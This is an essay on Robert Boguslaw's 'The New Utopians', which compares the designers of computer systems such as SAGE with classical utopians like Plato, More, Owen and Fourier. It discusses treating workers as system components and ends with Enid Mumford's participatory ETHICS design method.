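# Robert Boguslaw's comparison of computer system designers with classical utopian thinkers

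## Boguslaw, his 1965 book and the computer systems of his time

In *The New Utopians* (1965), the American sociologist Robert Boguslaw argued that the designers of large computer systems were heirs to Plato, Thomas More, Robert Owen and Charles Fourier. He wrote that both groups planned social orders for other people to live in, but that the system designers treated human beings as components to control or replace, whereas the earlier planners had made them the subject of the design.

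The classical utopians were a varied group. Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC, describes a just city in which philosophers rule and everyone else keeps to the work of his own class. More's *Utopia* (1516) describes an imaginary island republic without private property, which, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Utopian Socialism*, has overcome all social conflict and distress. Owen, a British mill owner, ran the cotton-mill village of New Lanark in Scotland as a model community and in 1825 founded another, New Harmony in Indiana, which broke up within a few years. Fourier, a Frenchman of Owen's generation, planned the phalanx, a settlement of about 1,600 people who, according to spiked's *In search of utopia* (2005), would form work groups around the tasks they liked.

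Boguslaw's new utopians were engineers, programmers and psychologists. He reportedly worked among them at the System Development Corporation (SDC) in California before he took a post in sociology at Washington University in St. Louis, which would make his book an insider's criticism. SDC did the kind of work he was writing about, system design, which means planning how machines, procedures and people work together to do a set task. People at the time also called it systems engineering or systems analysis, using the terms loosely. Besides the computer program, system design covers what an operator sees on his screen, which decisions he makes himself, and what everyone does when the machine breaks down.

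### SAGE

The major computer project of the 1950s was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the US Air Force built to defend North America against Soviet bombers. In *The System Builders*, Baum (1981) describes the arrangement it replaced as a patchwork of 150 radar stations and a corps of sky-watchers, all passing information by word of mouth. The worry was that a bomber flying near the speed of sound might reach its release point before the stations had worked out whose it was.

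SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with its own direction centre. Equipment at the radar sites converted the returns into digital signals and sent them to the centre over telephone lines. A computer there picked out the relevant signals, combined them into a track for each flight in the sector, and displayed the tracks on the operators' screens within a fraction of a second of the antennas receiving the signals. Operators at push-button consoles connected directly to the computer separated hostile aircraft from friendly ones, partly by checking the tracks against filed flight plans. They then chose interceptors and ordered them into the air with the computer's help. Each direction centre also sent its picture of the air to neighbouring sectors and to a combat centre above it. The North American Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs monitored and directed the whole system.

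Baum points out that the basic tasks of detecting, identifying and intercepting were not new. The designers shifted the work of receiving, processing and displaying information to computers, while operators still did the monitoring and made the critical decisions. Each direction centre had two computers so that one could take over if the other failed. If both failed, the surrounding centres were to extend their coverage.

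SAGE was exceptionally large for its time. A direction-centre computer, built by IBM, weighed 300 tons, held 58,000 vacuum tubes and filled 20,000 square feet, and the consoles and telephone equipment took up as much space again. Estimates of the total cost run from $4 billion to $12 billion. The usual figure is $8 billion, spread over several years when the entire US defence budget was $40 billion a year. That money paid for 26 sites, 25,000 telephone lines and 56 computers at $30 million each. On those figures, the computers account for only about a fifth of the total cost, and SDC's programming, at $150 million, for about 2 percent.

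The programs came to more than a million instructions, of which about 230,000 ran the centres and the rest were for tools, support and training. One 1955 recruit told Baum that he was unnerved when an experienced programmer claimed to have written a program 300 instructions long. SDC's managers first thought they would need about a hundred programmers, but by 1959 they had more than eight hundred on SAGE alone. *History of Computing #1*, from Dr. Dobb's, gives a similar number and estimates that a fifth of the world's programmers once worked on the project. The fraction is probably rough, because it is dated to 1953, two years before SDC's parent organisation sent its first five programmers to join the work.

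The first SAGE direction centre opened in June 1958 at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, and *Newsweek* wrote that the electronics supplemented "the fallible, comparatively slow-reacting mind and hand of man". The last sites opened in 1961. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, and American planners had begun to worry about missiles, which SAGE was neither designed nor able to handle.

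### Why the work needed psychologists

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced the initial design of SAGE. Staff from the System Development Corporation (SDC) joined the laboratory to develop the programs, then adapted them to each site, installed them and kept them up to date. Programming was SDC's second line of work. In an overview of its history, the company traced its origins to research on organisational behaviour at the Rand Corporation, a nonprofit institute in Santa Monica that advised the Air Force.

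The research began with a psychologist, John Kennedy. According to Marzocco's *The Story of SDD* (1956), Kennedy drew Rand's attention in August 1950 to the human factors in what people then called man-machine systems, and his suggestion of a psychology department led to a Systems Research Laboratory in May 1951. To study how an organisation behaves under stress, he and his colleagues built a near-replica of the air-defence radar station at Tacoma at the back of a Santa Monica billiard room and fed it imaginary air traffic. Aircraft appeared as patterns of 1s and 8s on printed paper that moved forward every thirty seconds to imitate a radar scan.

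Twenty-eight college students made up the crew for the first series of experiments, in June 1952. They coped even as the experimenters kept making the problem harder, and did better than the Air Force professionals whom the researchers had watched in the field. Baum attributes this to the laboratory's exercises, in which the whole team practised together often, against a gradually increasing threat, and heard immediately how it had done. The debriefings dealt with the crew's overall performance and avoided judging individuals.

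The comparison was not well controlled, since the students had a training regime that the airmen in the field lacked. The account also deserves some skepticism, because an SDC employee wrote it about SDC's founding success in a book that SDC published. The Air Force was convinced, though, especially after a second experiment in which its own crews improved even more. Those men became so absorbed that some had bad dreams about attackers getting through. When one officer broke his leg stepping off a platform, the crew kept working so smoothly that the experimenters did not notice for about ten minutes.

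In October 1954 the Air Force asked Rand to install the training program at 150 sites, and Rand began hiring many psychologists to develop and run it. By 1956 a thousand people were working on crew training and SAGE, more than in the rest of Rand. In October 1956 Rand's trustees voted to turn the division doing this work into a separate nonprofit company, SDC, which began formal operations at the end of 1957.

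These psychologists paid close attention to people, to morale and to how a team learns. But Kennedy's eventual goal was better performance in Air Force weapons and defence systems, and the scores measured how well the station did. Someone inclined to Boguslaw's view could take this as proof that even the human side of the work served the system. A defender of SDC could answer that the crews evidently cared about the goal themselves, enough to lose sleep over it.

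Training was one reason to bring in students of human behaviour. The other was that a designer has to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines, and that takes some theory of what people are good at. Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, a history of computing and white-collar work, shows how widely people were arguing about this in the early 1960s. One hope was that computers would take over the drudgery and leave the interesting work to human judgement. In 1960 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made the idea more precise by separating programmed decisions, which someone makes by following a fully specified plan, from non-programmed ones, which call for a general capacity to deal with problems intelligently. He thought research would keep moving the boundary by turning judgement into procedure, and that how far to go at any moment was a question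 of cost.

Simon also predicted that by 1985 machines would be technically capable of managing corporations, while people would still have much the same range of occupations. He found both predictions reassuring, but many of his contemporaries did not. In 1964 a group of academics and journalists warned in a manifesto, "The Triple Revolution", that military spending was contributing to technical changes that put people out of work, with minorities the worst affected. Two years later a presidential commission answered that unemployment was a failure of policy, and that good policy could spread the gains from higher productivity.

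Jobs were the most immediate concern in that debate, although Mamo notes that questions of dignity and authority kept coming up. Boguslaw's complaint is closer to those questions, since a worker who keeps his job at the console may still be treated as a component of the system.

The argument mattered more because system design spread beyond windowless blockhouses on air bases, as SDC had always intended. When Rand announced the new company in December 1957, SDC's president, Melvin Kappler, said he expected its skills in training and programming to apply equally well to nonmilitary problems. The company went on to build systems for police forces and welfare offices, and Baum's chapter on 1964 to 1969 has a part headed "The Era of Civil Systems". The same methods less obviously suit a city than an air-defence crew, which has a narrow task and already lives under military orders.

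### The book and its first readers

Prentice-Hall published the 213-page *The New Utopians: A Study of System Design and Social Change* in 1965. In it, Boguslaw compares system designers with classical utopian thinkers. He also sorts system design into four approaches, which range from modelling every situation in advance to altering an existing system piece by piece.

The book quickly reached the profession it criticised. Maynard Shelly (1965) published a two-page review the year it appeared in the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*, a journal of mathematical methods for military planning. The journal's readers did work closely related to that of the designers Boguslaw criticised, and some may well have seen their own work in his description.

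*The New Utopians* won the Society for the Study of Social Problems' C. Wright Mills Award for 1965, the second year on the list of winners in *C. Wright Mills Award*. The choice looks unusual beside the winners from nearby years. The 1964 and 1966 awards went to books on delinquency and on law enforcement, and in 1967 a study of street-corner men shared the award with a book on delinquency research. Boguslaw had treated a group of well-paid technical professionals as a social problem. This suited an award named after Mills, who wrote about the powerful. Mamo credits Mills's engagement with Max Weber, the German theorist of bureaucracy, with helping to turn the American left's attention from class struggle to administration. The next winning book to deal with computers was James Rule's book on surveillance, which shared the award in 1973.

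A very similar idea appeared in print within a year. Seligman (1966), reviewing a book by the socialist writer Michael Harrington, warned of "a new breed of utopians" that included scientists, systems men, computer experts and corporate oligarchs. He thought they wanted to control others. Because they sought only reliability, and human beings are notoriously unreliable, they had to ignore the human consequences of what they did. He does not name Boguslaw in the passage, and may have taken the phrase from Boguslaw's book or arrived at it independently.

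Seligman was harsher about motives. He contrasted the gentle dreamers of the past with new utopians who had almost enough power to make their fantasies come true. This oversimplifies the history, since Owen managed a working mill village long before computers existed, and the rulers Plato imagined were not especially gentle.

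## How far system designers resemble Plato, More, Owen and Fourier

Boguslaw's comparison comes down to four claims:

1. The classical utopians and the system designers both reject the existing order as a starting point.
2. Both design a whole, and each part gets its place from the plan.
3. Both choose values for the people who will live or work inside the design.
4. The classical utopians made people the subject of the design, while the new utopians deal in "non-people" and people substitutes.

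Someone could accept the likeness and reject the contrast, or the reverse, so the claims need separate tests.

### The "non-people" passage

Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, and his co-author Barrington Nevitt picked out the contrast between system designers and the classical utopians. In *Ultima Laputa*, a passage of their book *Take Today* (1972), they quote Boguslaw as writing that the new utopians "are concerned with non-people and with people substitutes". He added that these designers plan with computer hardware, system procedures, functional analysis and heuristics, and that their solutions increasingly call for fewer people in the new machine systems and a narrower "scope of responsibility" for those who remain.

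Boguslaw makes two complaints here, and either could be true without the other. A firm might dismiss half its clerks and give the rest more to decide, or keep them all and leave them nothing to decide. He also describes a trend ("increasingly"), but the quoted lines include no figures for it.

McLuhan and Nevitt's full heading for the passage is "Ultima Laputa: Where Men Are Faceless Tentacles of Computers". Laputa is the flying island in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, whose rulers are so absorbed in mathematics and music that servants have to tap them before they will listen to anyone. Five pages later, McLuhan and Nevitt criticize the forecasters Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener for making projections for the year 2000 with no human content, and lament that anyone takes such "quantifiers and planners" seriously.

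Boguslaw's words therefore became support for a broader argument against people who reason about society in numbers. The heading also overstates his point by making men into limbs of the computer, whereas he wrote about fewer men with less responsibility. The extract leaves out Plato and the others, so it gives his criticism without the comparison. Swift is also an awkward source for an argument that blames computers, because he was mocking planners who calculate and ignore people in 1726, long before computers existed.

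### Starting afresh and planning the whole

The Marxists Internet Archive accuses the utopian socialists of taking their vision ready-made from their own minds instead of deriving it from criticism of existing conditions, a charge that resembles Boguslaw's first claim. It is unfair to More, at least, because much of the first book of *Utopia* is about England, where landlords were fencing off farmland for sheep and courts were hanging thieves who had no other way to eat. Owen began with a working mill and altered it over many years.

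More may not have been proposing a new order, whereas someone who writes the specification for a radar console intends it to be built. Ramiro Avilés and Davis (2012), in *Utopian Moments*, point out that utopian works often subvert their own claims, and they call *Utopia* a masterwork of this kind. More named his island "no-place" and gave its main advocate a surname that means roughly "peddler of nonsense". At the end, the character named More says he would like to see many Utopian customs at home but hardly expects to.

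The system designers also built on what already existed. SAGE, the air-defence network, took over its basic tasks from the arrangement it replaced. Its designers rejected the existing way of doing those tasks but accepted the tasks themselves. If they had started by questioning whether the country needed air defence, they would probably have lost the contract.

The claim about designing a whole is better supported. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Adeimantus objects that the guardians, who have no houses or gold of their own, will not be very happy. Socrates answers that he is founding the city for the happiness of the whole, not of one class. He compares himself to someone painting a statue, who must not make the eyes purple just because they are the finest part and purple is the finest colour. Each part should get what suits its place in the whole. System designers reason in much the same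 way when they decide what an operator will see on screen, because they start from what the station has to do.

The resulting places can look alike, too. A writer in The New York Review of Books complained of the monotonous symmetry of planned societies, citing More's citizens, who wear clothes of one colour like conscripts or convicts, and Owen's, who live in rectangular units like barracks.

But many other people design wholes. Widmer (1981), in *Utopia and Liberty*, treats the writing of constitutions as a schematic kind of utopianism. He also notes that the economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the arrogance of people who try to construct institutions by reason, but later proposed a new form of legislature and himself called it a utopia. If the label fits Hayek, it does little to distinguish system designers from other people, so Boguslaw's comparison needs a narrower sense of "utopian".

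### Popper's distinction and the limits of a system

The main objection to the comparison is that an air-defence or payroll system is not a society. The designer of a payroll system has no control over a clerk's family, church or vote. Designers also don't decide what a system is for, since they work for clients who want bombers intercepted or wages paid.

The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished utopian from piecemeal social engineering in his attack on Plato in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A utopian engineer first settles the ultimate aim of society, then draws a blueprint of the whole, and only then considers how to get there. A piecemeal engineer looks for the most urgent evils and fights them by changing single institutions, for example by introducing health insurance or a new kind of court.

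Popper argues for the piecemeal method mainly because it makes mistakes easier to find and correct. Every reform has unexpected results. Reformers who have changed one institution can see what went wrong and fix it while the harm is still bearable, but if they have changed everything at once, they can't tell which change did the damage. Rebuilding a whole society also takes strong central power, and rulers who are fully committed to a blueprint have a reason to suppress complaints, which are the information they need to find their mistakes.

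System design is piecemeal in scope. Payroll is one function of one organisation, and even SAGE was a single institution aimed at a definite danger. Its method is harder to classify. Popper wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that piecemeal and utopian engineering differ less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises. By that test, a designer who alters an existing system step by step is a piecemeal engineer, while one who fixes the whole design in advance and then installs it at dozens of sites works in a more utopian way, though within a limited scope.

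How dangerous this is depends on how much the designer can foresee. Hoos (1967), in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems*, quotes Boguslaw's conditions for a complete mathematical model of a real system. The designer must have accurately predicted the range of situations in which action can occur and the various states of the system, and techniques must exist to solve the model. Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, thought that designers could meet these conditions for missiles and rockets but not for social affairs, where too many of the variables are hard to measure and some may not even have been identified.

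Hoos classed a radar network as a physical system, with tangible components and identifiable outputs. That description doesn't quite fit SAGE, which also depended on what tired crews did late at night. Still, a radar network does differ from a city, and Hoos was watching people move from working on one to working on the other. California had hired aerospace companies to study waste, transport, information handling and crime, and gave them six months for the crime study. Some members of these teams held titles such as "chief of socio-economic studies" in fields they knew, at best, from an undergraduate minor. Popper's warning applies much more to that work than to air defence.

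One reply to the objection that a system is not a society is that even a bounded system fixes how people act while they are in it, and some people spend most of their waking hours in one. The computer scientist Mowshowitz (1977) describes how this happens in a public lecture, *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*. An organisation that installs a computer system breaks complicated decisions into routine procedures. Questions of policy then become questions of technique, and the people who used to decide them have fewer chances to use their own judgment.

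Mowshowitz also doubted that a system's effects stay within its boundary. He imagined a company that merges several scattered factories into one. Its analysts consider the new plant, packaging and distribution, but not the wider effects of the extra energy use and waste, which fall on everyone else. On this view, the analysts choose the boundary as part of the design, and their choice suits the company.

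He relies more on history and illustrations than on measurement, so in the lecture he explains how a system can narrow people's judgment but does not establish how often this happens. He also grants that the same technology could in principle support radically different forms of organisation, and he looks to the growth of bureaucracy for the explanation. This shifts much of the blame from the system designer to the client.

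I think the reply is right about conduct but weaker about society. A clerk who hates the payroll system can resign, whereas a citizen of More's Utopia needs permission to travel and becomes a slave if he twice leaves his district without it. An airman at a console is somewhere in between, since he can't simply walk out, but the Air Force put him under orders, not the system designer.

### Who chooses the values

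The client's role matters even more for the claim about values. Taken at face value, it means the designer isn't responsible for them, because the Air Force wanted air defence and he worked out how to provide it.

Yet clients often did not know exactly what they wanted. Hoos reports that experts disagreed over whether a systems analyst needs a clear objective at the start. Charles Hitch, whom she describes as the acclaimed father of the method, wrote that the Rand Corporation had never been able to define satisfactory objectives at the start of a major system study. He regarded learning about objectives as the purpose of such work. If he was right, the analyst helps set the goal that he later says he was given. Hoos adds that the analyst also chooses which alternatives to compare and which variables to include in the model, and judges whose costs and benefits count.

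Mowshowitz argues that managers treat efficiency, economy and productivity as universal values, although they define them by their own organisation's costs and benefits. When someone proposes including wider social questions in the calculation, they dismiss the idea as "utopian nonsense". Planners were therefore already using "utopian" as an insult against people with concerns like Boguslaw's when he applied it to them.

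System designers choose values, but mostly small ones, within a purpose that someone else pays for, and often without saying so. Plato spent ten books arguing that a just life is better than an unjust one, and readers can dispute that argument more easily than a value that appears only in the choice of variables in a model.

Fourier fits the claim less well than the others because he denied that he was choosing values. He held that God had given people their passions and that existing society was at fault for thwarting them, though he still had to decide what those passions were.

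### People as the subject of the design

Plato, More, Owen and Fourier each planned at least one arrangement that is directly relevant to the contrast between people as subjects and people as components.

**Plato.** In Book V of the *Republic*, Socrates reminds Glaucon that he breeds his hunting dogs from the best animals, and proposes breeding the guardians the same way. The rulers decide how many marriages to hold, to keep the population steady through war and disease. They pair the best men with the best women as often as possible, and rig a lottery so that the others blame their luck. Nurses take the children away, and no parent knows his own child. The rulers have already sorted the young by testing their memory and their resistance to fear and pleasure.

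Few cases of treating people as parts with required properties are clearer than this one. Widmer remarks that even the privileged guardians have less liberty than some Athenians of the time may have enjoyed. In Boguslaw's favour, the whole dialogue is an inquiry into the human soul, and Plato gives the city three classes to match the soul's reason, spirit and desire. Human beings are certainly his subject, but he was still willing to treat them as breeding stock.

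In More's *Utopia*, people work six hours a day, three before the midday meal and three after it, and sleep for eight. The chief task of officials called syphogrants is to make sure that nobody sits idle. Six hours are enough because everyone works, and the authorities shorten the day when there is a surplus. The purpose of this schedule, which resembles a shift system, is to give citizens as much time as possible to cultivate their minds. It would be unusual for a system designer to cut operators' hours so that they could attend lectures, so More's working day supports the contrast between system designers and classical utopians.

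Slaves in More's Utopia have roughly the role that a machine would have in a later design. They slaughter the animals, because the Utopians think butchery gradually destroys a citizen's compassion, and they do the heavy and dirty work in the dining halls. Some are criminals, some are prisoners of war, and others are foreigners who had been sentenced to death at home. More protects his citizens' character by giving the degrading jobs to people whose character he worries about less.

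The most damaging evidence against the contrast comes from an address to factory superintendents that Owen printed with his essays *A New View of Society* (1813–16). He observed that they took great care to keep their machinery clean and in good repair, and asked what they might gain by giving equal attention to their workers, whom he called "vital machines". He promised returns of fifty and in many cases a hundred per cent on money spent this way. Owen was using the language of the operating unit a century and a half before Boguslaw complained about it.

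Owen was talking to employers, and may have chosen the argument he thought would persuade them. The Marxists Internet Archive describes the wages, conditions and schooling he provided at New Lanark as more than a century ahead of their time. But he also hung a small block of wood beside each worker, with a colour showing how well that person had behaved the day before, and had the results recorded in a book. He apparently saw no conflict between caring about his workers and managing them as equipment.

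Fourier calculated more than Plato, More or Owen. He listed twelve passions, derived 810 types of character from their combinations, and included one man and one woman of each type in his ideal phalanx, for a total of 1,620 people. Judged only by this arithmetic, he might seem the closest of the four to a system designer.

But Fourier used it for the opposite purpose. According to spiked, he thought people hated work because it stifled the spirit, and he wanted a system in which they would "constantly and passionately prefer work to idleness". One of the passions he describes is a craving for variety, so members change jobs every hour or two. Some children love dirt, so bands of them collect the refuse. Fourier takes people as they are and arranges the work to suit them, while a system designer usually starts from a fixed task and asks what people can contribute to it.

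Commentators disagree about how much room this leaves the individual. The Marxists Internet Archive says that Fourier's vision rests on the absolute suppression of individualism, whereas Widmer calls his schemes decentralist and entrepreneurial and stresses his insistence on human variety. Widmer's reading seems more accurate, because Fourier's need for 810 kinds of person is hard to reconcile with a wish to suppress individuality.

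Fourier therefore strongly supports Boguslaw's contrast, and More supports it only for citizens. Plato and Owen, however, treat people as material to shape for a purpose. Boguslaw can't distinguish the older planners from system designers by their kindness or by a reluctance to calculate.

He could rest it on replacement. A phalanx without people would be absurd, because their satisfaction is what it produces. A direction centre that found and intercepted every bomber with nobody inside would count as a triumph. Plato and Owen pass this test as well, since neither could have wanted an empty city or an empty New Harmony. (Owen the mill manager might have accepted an empty mill.)

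A designer of air defence could fairly answer that he is protecting millions of people, though they don't work at the consoles. This answer makes the contrast with the classical utopias more exact. In those utopias, apart from the slaves, the people who maintain the order are also the people it exists for. In large computer systems, the operators and the people served are often different, and the designer can then regard the operators as a cost.

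### Whether the four belong together

*Perfection and Progress* (1974), by the political scientist Elisabeth Hansot, offers an independent check on Boguslaw's grouping. According to a review in VQR, an American literary quarterly, Hansot separates classical utopias from modern ones. A classical utopia is a way of reaching agreement about standards, and it depends on a reality beyond the senses. Even the city in the *Republic* is only an imperfect copy of the ideal of justice. Modern utopians usually start from a diversity of values, and by the nineteenth century they aimed mainly to change social arrangements rather than human nature.

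Hansot's classical examples are Plato, More and Johann Valentin Andreae's *Christianopolis*, and her modern ones are Edward Bellamy, H. G. Wells and William Dean Howells. Owen and Fourier are not among her examples, but both seem to belong with the moderns. Fourier leaves human nature as it is and changes everything around it. Owen expected better surroundings to form better characters, which fits Hansot's observation that modern utopians believe man's future environment will influence his nature.

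If so, the four men whom Boguslaw treats as one tradition fall on both sides of her line, and system designers look much more like Owen and Fourier than like Plato. They change arrangements, and they want to see their designs built, as their clients expect. At the end of Book IX of the *Republic*, Socrates says that it makes no difference whether his city exists anywhere, since it is a pattern by which a person can order his own life.

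Hansot's main criticism of the modern utopians was that they had no standpoint outside the society they had created from which to criticise it. This also applies to a designer who judges a system by its own performance scores. He can find out whether a station is tracking more aircraft than last year, but not whether the work is worth a person's time.

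## How system design turns people into components

A designer's starting point strongly affects how much the people in a system get to decide. Boguslaw distinguished four approaches, which he called formalist, heuristic, operating unit and ad hoc. They differ most when something happens that nobody planned for. An example would be an airliner with a dead radio that strays from its flight plan and heads towards a radar station.

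### Four places to start

A formalist designer explicitly models every situation he expects the system to meet and works out a response to each. If his model includes airliners with dead radios, the station handles them quickly and in the same way every time. If it doesn't, the procedure puts such an airliner in whichever category fits best, perhaps "hostile", and an operator who sees the mistake may have no button for reporting it. The station's crew can't do anything the designer didn't foresee a need for.

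With the heuristic approach, the designer chooses guiding principles that he hopes will cover unforeseen situations. One might be to try every means of contact before treating an aircraft as an enemy. The crew keeps some discretion if the designer lets people interpret the principle instead of programming an interpretation into the machine, but he still sets the priorities. Boguslaw lists heuristics among the new utopians' planning tools in the lines that McLuhan and Nevitt quote, so he evidently didn't exempt this approach from his criticism.

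An ad hoc designer changes an existing system step by step, with no fixed picture of the final system. He would probably respond to the airliner afterwards, by adding a telephone line or an extra check. The crew's habits survive until someone has a reason to change them. But jobs can disappear one at a time without anyone deciding that the station should run with fewer people.

The operating unit approach starts from operating units, which are people or machines regarded only as parts with known performance. The designer selects or trains reliable units and builds the system out of them. The resulting station needn't be rigid. If he has picked people who stay calm and think for themselves, they may handle the airliner better than they would by following any written procedure. But once he describes an operator by speed, error rate and cost, he can compare that operator directly with a machine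 and replace one with the other.

Boguslaw's example of the operating unit approach is reportedly *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community that shapes its members' behaviour by scientific methods. The example fits well because the community's planners try to produce people who can cope with temptation in general, rather than writing a rule for every temptation. Small children are given lollipops dipped in powdered sugar, so that a single lick shows, and may eat them later if they have held out. Older children who come home hungry from a long walk have to stand in front of their soup for five minutes. Plato's tests for future guardians would have been nearly as good an example.

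Like Plato and Owen, Skinner's planners treat people as material but don't want to replace them. They want members to be content, and members work only about four hours a day.

A much-quoted passage attributed to Boguslaw lists the defects of human beings as operating units, including their wish to design their own part of the system. He was probably mimicking the designer rather than giving his own view. He objected elsewhere that new systems narrow people's "scope of responsibility", and it would be odd for him to count a wish for more responsibility as a fault. The satire works because a designer who compares people with other materials can describe that wish only as unreliability.

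### What a score leaves out

An invented example shows how a designer can reach this point without wishing the operators any harm. Suppose a station must follow 300 aircraft an hour. Ten operators miss 2 percent of them, or six, while a machine with one supervisor misses 1 percent, or three. The designer measures only the number of aircraft missed, so he recommends the machine, and on that measure he is right. Nine people lose their jobs and the station loses the operators' judgement, but his measure includes neither loss.

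The score leaves out lost jobs and lost judgement for different reasons. Nobody can express a lost job as a number of missed aircraft, so better measurement wouldn't help. Someone would have to decide that jobs matter. Judgement could affect the score if the designer tested the station in conditions the machine's makers hadn't expected.

Suppose such conditions arise in one hour out of twenty. In the other nineteen hours, the machine misses three fewer aircraft per hour, a total of 57 fewer. The operators would do better overall only if, in the unusual hour, they caught more than 57 aircraft that the machine would miss. If unusual conditions arise in only one hour out of a hundred, they would have to catch more than 297, which is almost every aircraft in the sky. A designer who took judgement into account might still be right to choose the machine. But this arithmetic treats all misses as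 equal, so an average over a hundred hours is a poor guide if the bombers come in the unusual hour.

The engineer Mike Cooley thought designers had a professional reason for overlooking judgement. By convention, a system counts as scientific only if it is predictable, repeatable and mathematically measurable, and these requirements tend to exclude judgement, intuition and imagination. He argued that people's ability to handle uncertainty can make a system more robust. Judging by the break-even figures, this depends heavily on how often surprises come and how much is at stake. Cooley also cited a warning from Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics, that people can in theory criticise a machine but may do so too late to have any effect. The one remaining supervisor, with 300 aircraft to watch, would face this difficulty.

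### The designer's mandate

By choosing missed aircraft as the measure, the designer also decided which losses would count. An argument about power associated with Boguslaw starts from this value judgment. The designer had no mandate to make it, since the operators hadn't elected him or agreed to his measure, and he may have thought of the choice as a technical detail that needed nobody's agreement. The argument then holds that mastery over nature can become control of some people by others. Radar lets people see through darkness and cloud, but the operators may have less freedom than the sky-watchers before them because they follow a procedure that someone else wrote.

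The third step holds only where some people choose the tools and others have to use them, as in most workplaces. It doesn't hold for a washing machine, which gives its owner some mastery over nature without putting anyone under orders.

A designer might answer that the power is the client's, since only the station's commander can buy the machine and send nine operators home.

The historian David Noble offered an answer to this objection. He agreed that the power belongs to other people, but argued that designers rely on it. They design most industrial and military systems expecting that someone will have the power to make them work, and this affects what they regard as practical. A procedure that requires a hundred clerks to enter data in a fixed order is practical if a manager can order them to do it, but may be a bad design if he has to persuade them. Noble added that access to power and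 its huge resources allows technical people to dream on a large scale. Fourier also had large dreams, but he lacked the resources and spent years waiting for a rich patron.

In Noble's account, the designer is more an accomplice than a ruler, which seems about right. The account also implies that a designer with better intentions will achieve little unless the people in charge support him. The British social scientist Enid Mumford spent about forty years finding out whether that was true.

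### Enid Mumford's alternative

Mumford quoted Boguslaw in her book *Values, Technology and Work* (1981). She told Porra and Hirschheim (2007), in *A Lifetime of Theory and Action on the Ethical Use of Computers*, that she started out as a personnel manager in an aircraft factory and then ran a department that made alarm clocks. When computers appeared, she began studying their effects, first in a bank and then in a factory.

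She worked in the tradition of sociotechnical design, which means designing the technology and the work of its users together, with the users taking part. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, traces it to the Tavistock Institute in London, whose founders wanted to apply methods they had developed for treating war-damaged soldiers to industrial work. Two of its principles bear on unforeseen events. Fred Emery, an early member, argued that workers should have more skills than they normally need, because spare skills make a system more reliable when something unexpected happens. Philip Herbst argued that managers should tell workers what to do but not how to do it. The designer of the invented station saw the operators' unused skills as a cost, but Emery would have seen them as a reserve.

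Mumford turned these ideas into a method called ETHICS, short for Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems. It rests on the assumption that the machine doesn't dictate the job. Mumford held that most computer systems can accept a variety of ways of dividing up the work, provided that analysts don't design in technical constraints. According to Leitch and Warren (2010), in *ETHICS*, committees of users, managers and computer staff carried out the early version in seven steps:

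1. Survey the staff to find out what they need from their work.
2. Use the results to set human objectives for the new system.
3. List possible technical solutions and possible social ones.
4. Combine them into sociotechnical solutions.
5. Rank the combinations by how well they meet the objectives and the needs.
6. Draw up detailed work plans for the best few.
7. Evaluate the plans and put the best one into practice.

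In the 1980s Mumford expanded this to fifteen stages. The new first stage was to ask whether any change was needed, and the last was to check the finished system against its objectives.

Mumford's method could change which designs people look for, as well as how they score them. Suppose that five operators working with the machine in the invented station would also miss only three aircraft an hour. On the designer's measure, this arrangement ties with the single supervisor and costs more, so he has no reason to look for it, but a committee with a job-satisfaction objective does. The method has no rule for weighing missed aircraft against good jobs, so the committee still has to make that choice, but now some of the people choosing will work in the resulting system.

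How much participation helps with the missing mandate depends on its form, and Leitch and Warren describe three. In the consultative form, an existing committee asks users how a change would affect them, and can then ignore the answers. In the representative form, a cross-section of users joins the design group with the same powers as its other members. In the consensus form, all the affected staff take part and elect the people who draw up the design. Only the consensus form comes close to giving the designers a mandate from the people who will work in the system.

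### The clerks who designed their own office

Porra and Hirschheim describe a project at Turners Asbestos Cement, a British company whose analysts wanted to move the sales office's accounts onto computer terminals. Mumford surveyed the clerks about their jobs and discussed the results with them in small groups. Many problems came up, and someone suggested that the clerks think about solutions.

Mumford then forgot about the suggestion. She passed the survey results to the technical designers, who designed what they considered an excellent sociotechnical system and presented it to the clerks. The designers expected applause, but the clerks were silent. Then a senior clerk thanked them politely and said the clerks had also been designing a new structure for the office. He produced a plan that solved most of the office's problems with efficiency and job satisfaction, and the company adopted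 it.

These clerks had done what a designer dislikes in an operating unit, and this had improved the office. The story shows that even sympathetic designers can leave people out. In a 1974 paper, Mumford and her colleague Bo Hedberg wrote that designers' picture of users would perhaps change most when users got up and shouted "we are not as you think we are". The story covers only one office, though, and the account gives no figures for errors or output before and after.

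Not everyone wants to design his own job. At Rolls-Royce, Mumford helped the staff of a demoralised invoice department plan its reorganisation into teams, each handling everything for its own group of suppliers. Some clerks found this too demanding and asked to stay on routine work, so the company set up a service centre for them. The department's morale recovered, and other parts of the company became interested in recruiting its staff. A designer would have been wrong to assume that all the clerks wanted more responsibility, or that none did.

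Participation doesn't guarantee a useful system, either. The American computer maker Digital lost millions of dollars a year because its sales staff specified customers' machines incorrectly. It developed a program called XSEL to help them. The design group included members of the sales force and consulted the rest when arguments were hard to settle. The sales offices were enthusiastic when XSEL arrived, but they gradually stopped using it because it added a step to their work, and a salesperson could make a rough specification in his head faster than XSEL could work through its 15,000 rules. The mistakes increased again. Mumford's 2006 history includes XSEL among the projects "brought to a successful conclusion and implemented", which is true of the launch but omits that the sales offices stopped using it.

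### Mumford's later judgement

By 2006 Mumford had concluded that few companies had any long-term success with sociotechnical design. Its prospects had looked much better in the 1970s. By 1973 Sweden had between 500 and 1,000 projects to improve work. Norway passed a law that gave workers the right to demand jobs with variety, opportunities to learn and some power to make decisions. At its Kalmar plant, Volvo replaced the assembly line with groups that each built a whole car.

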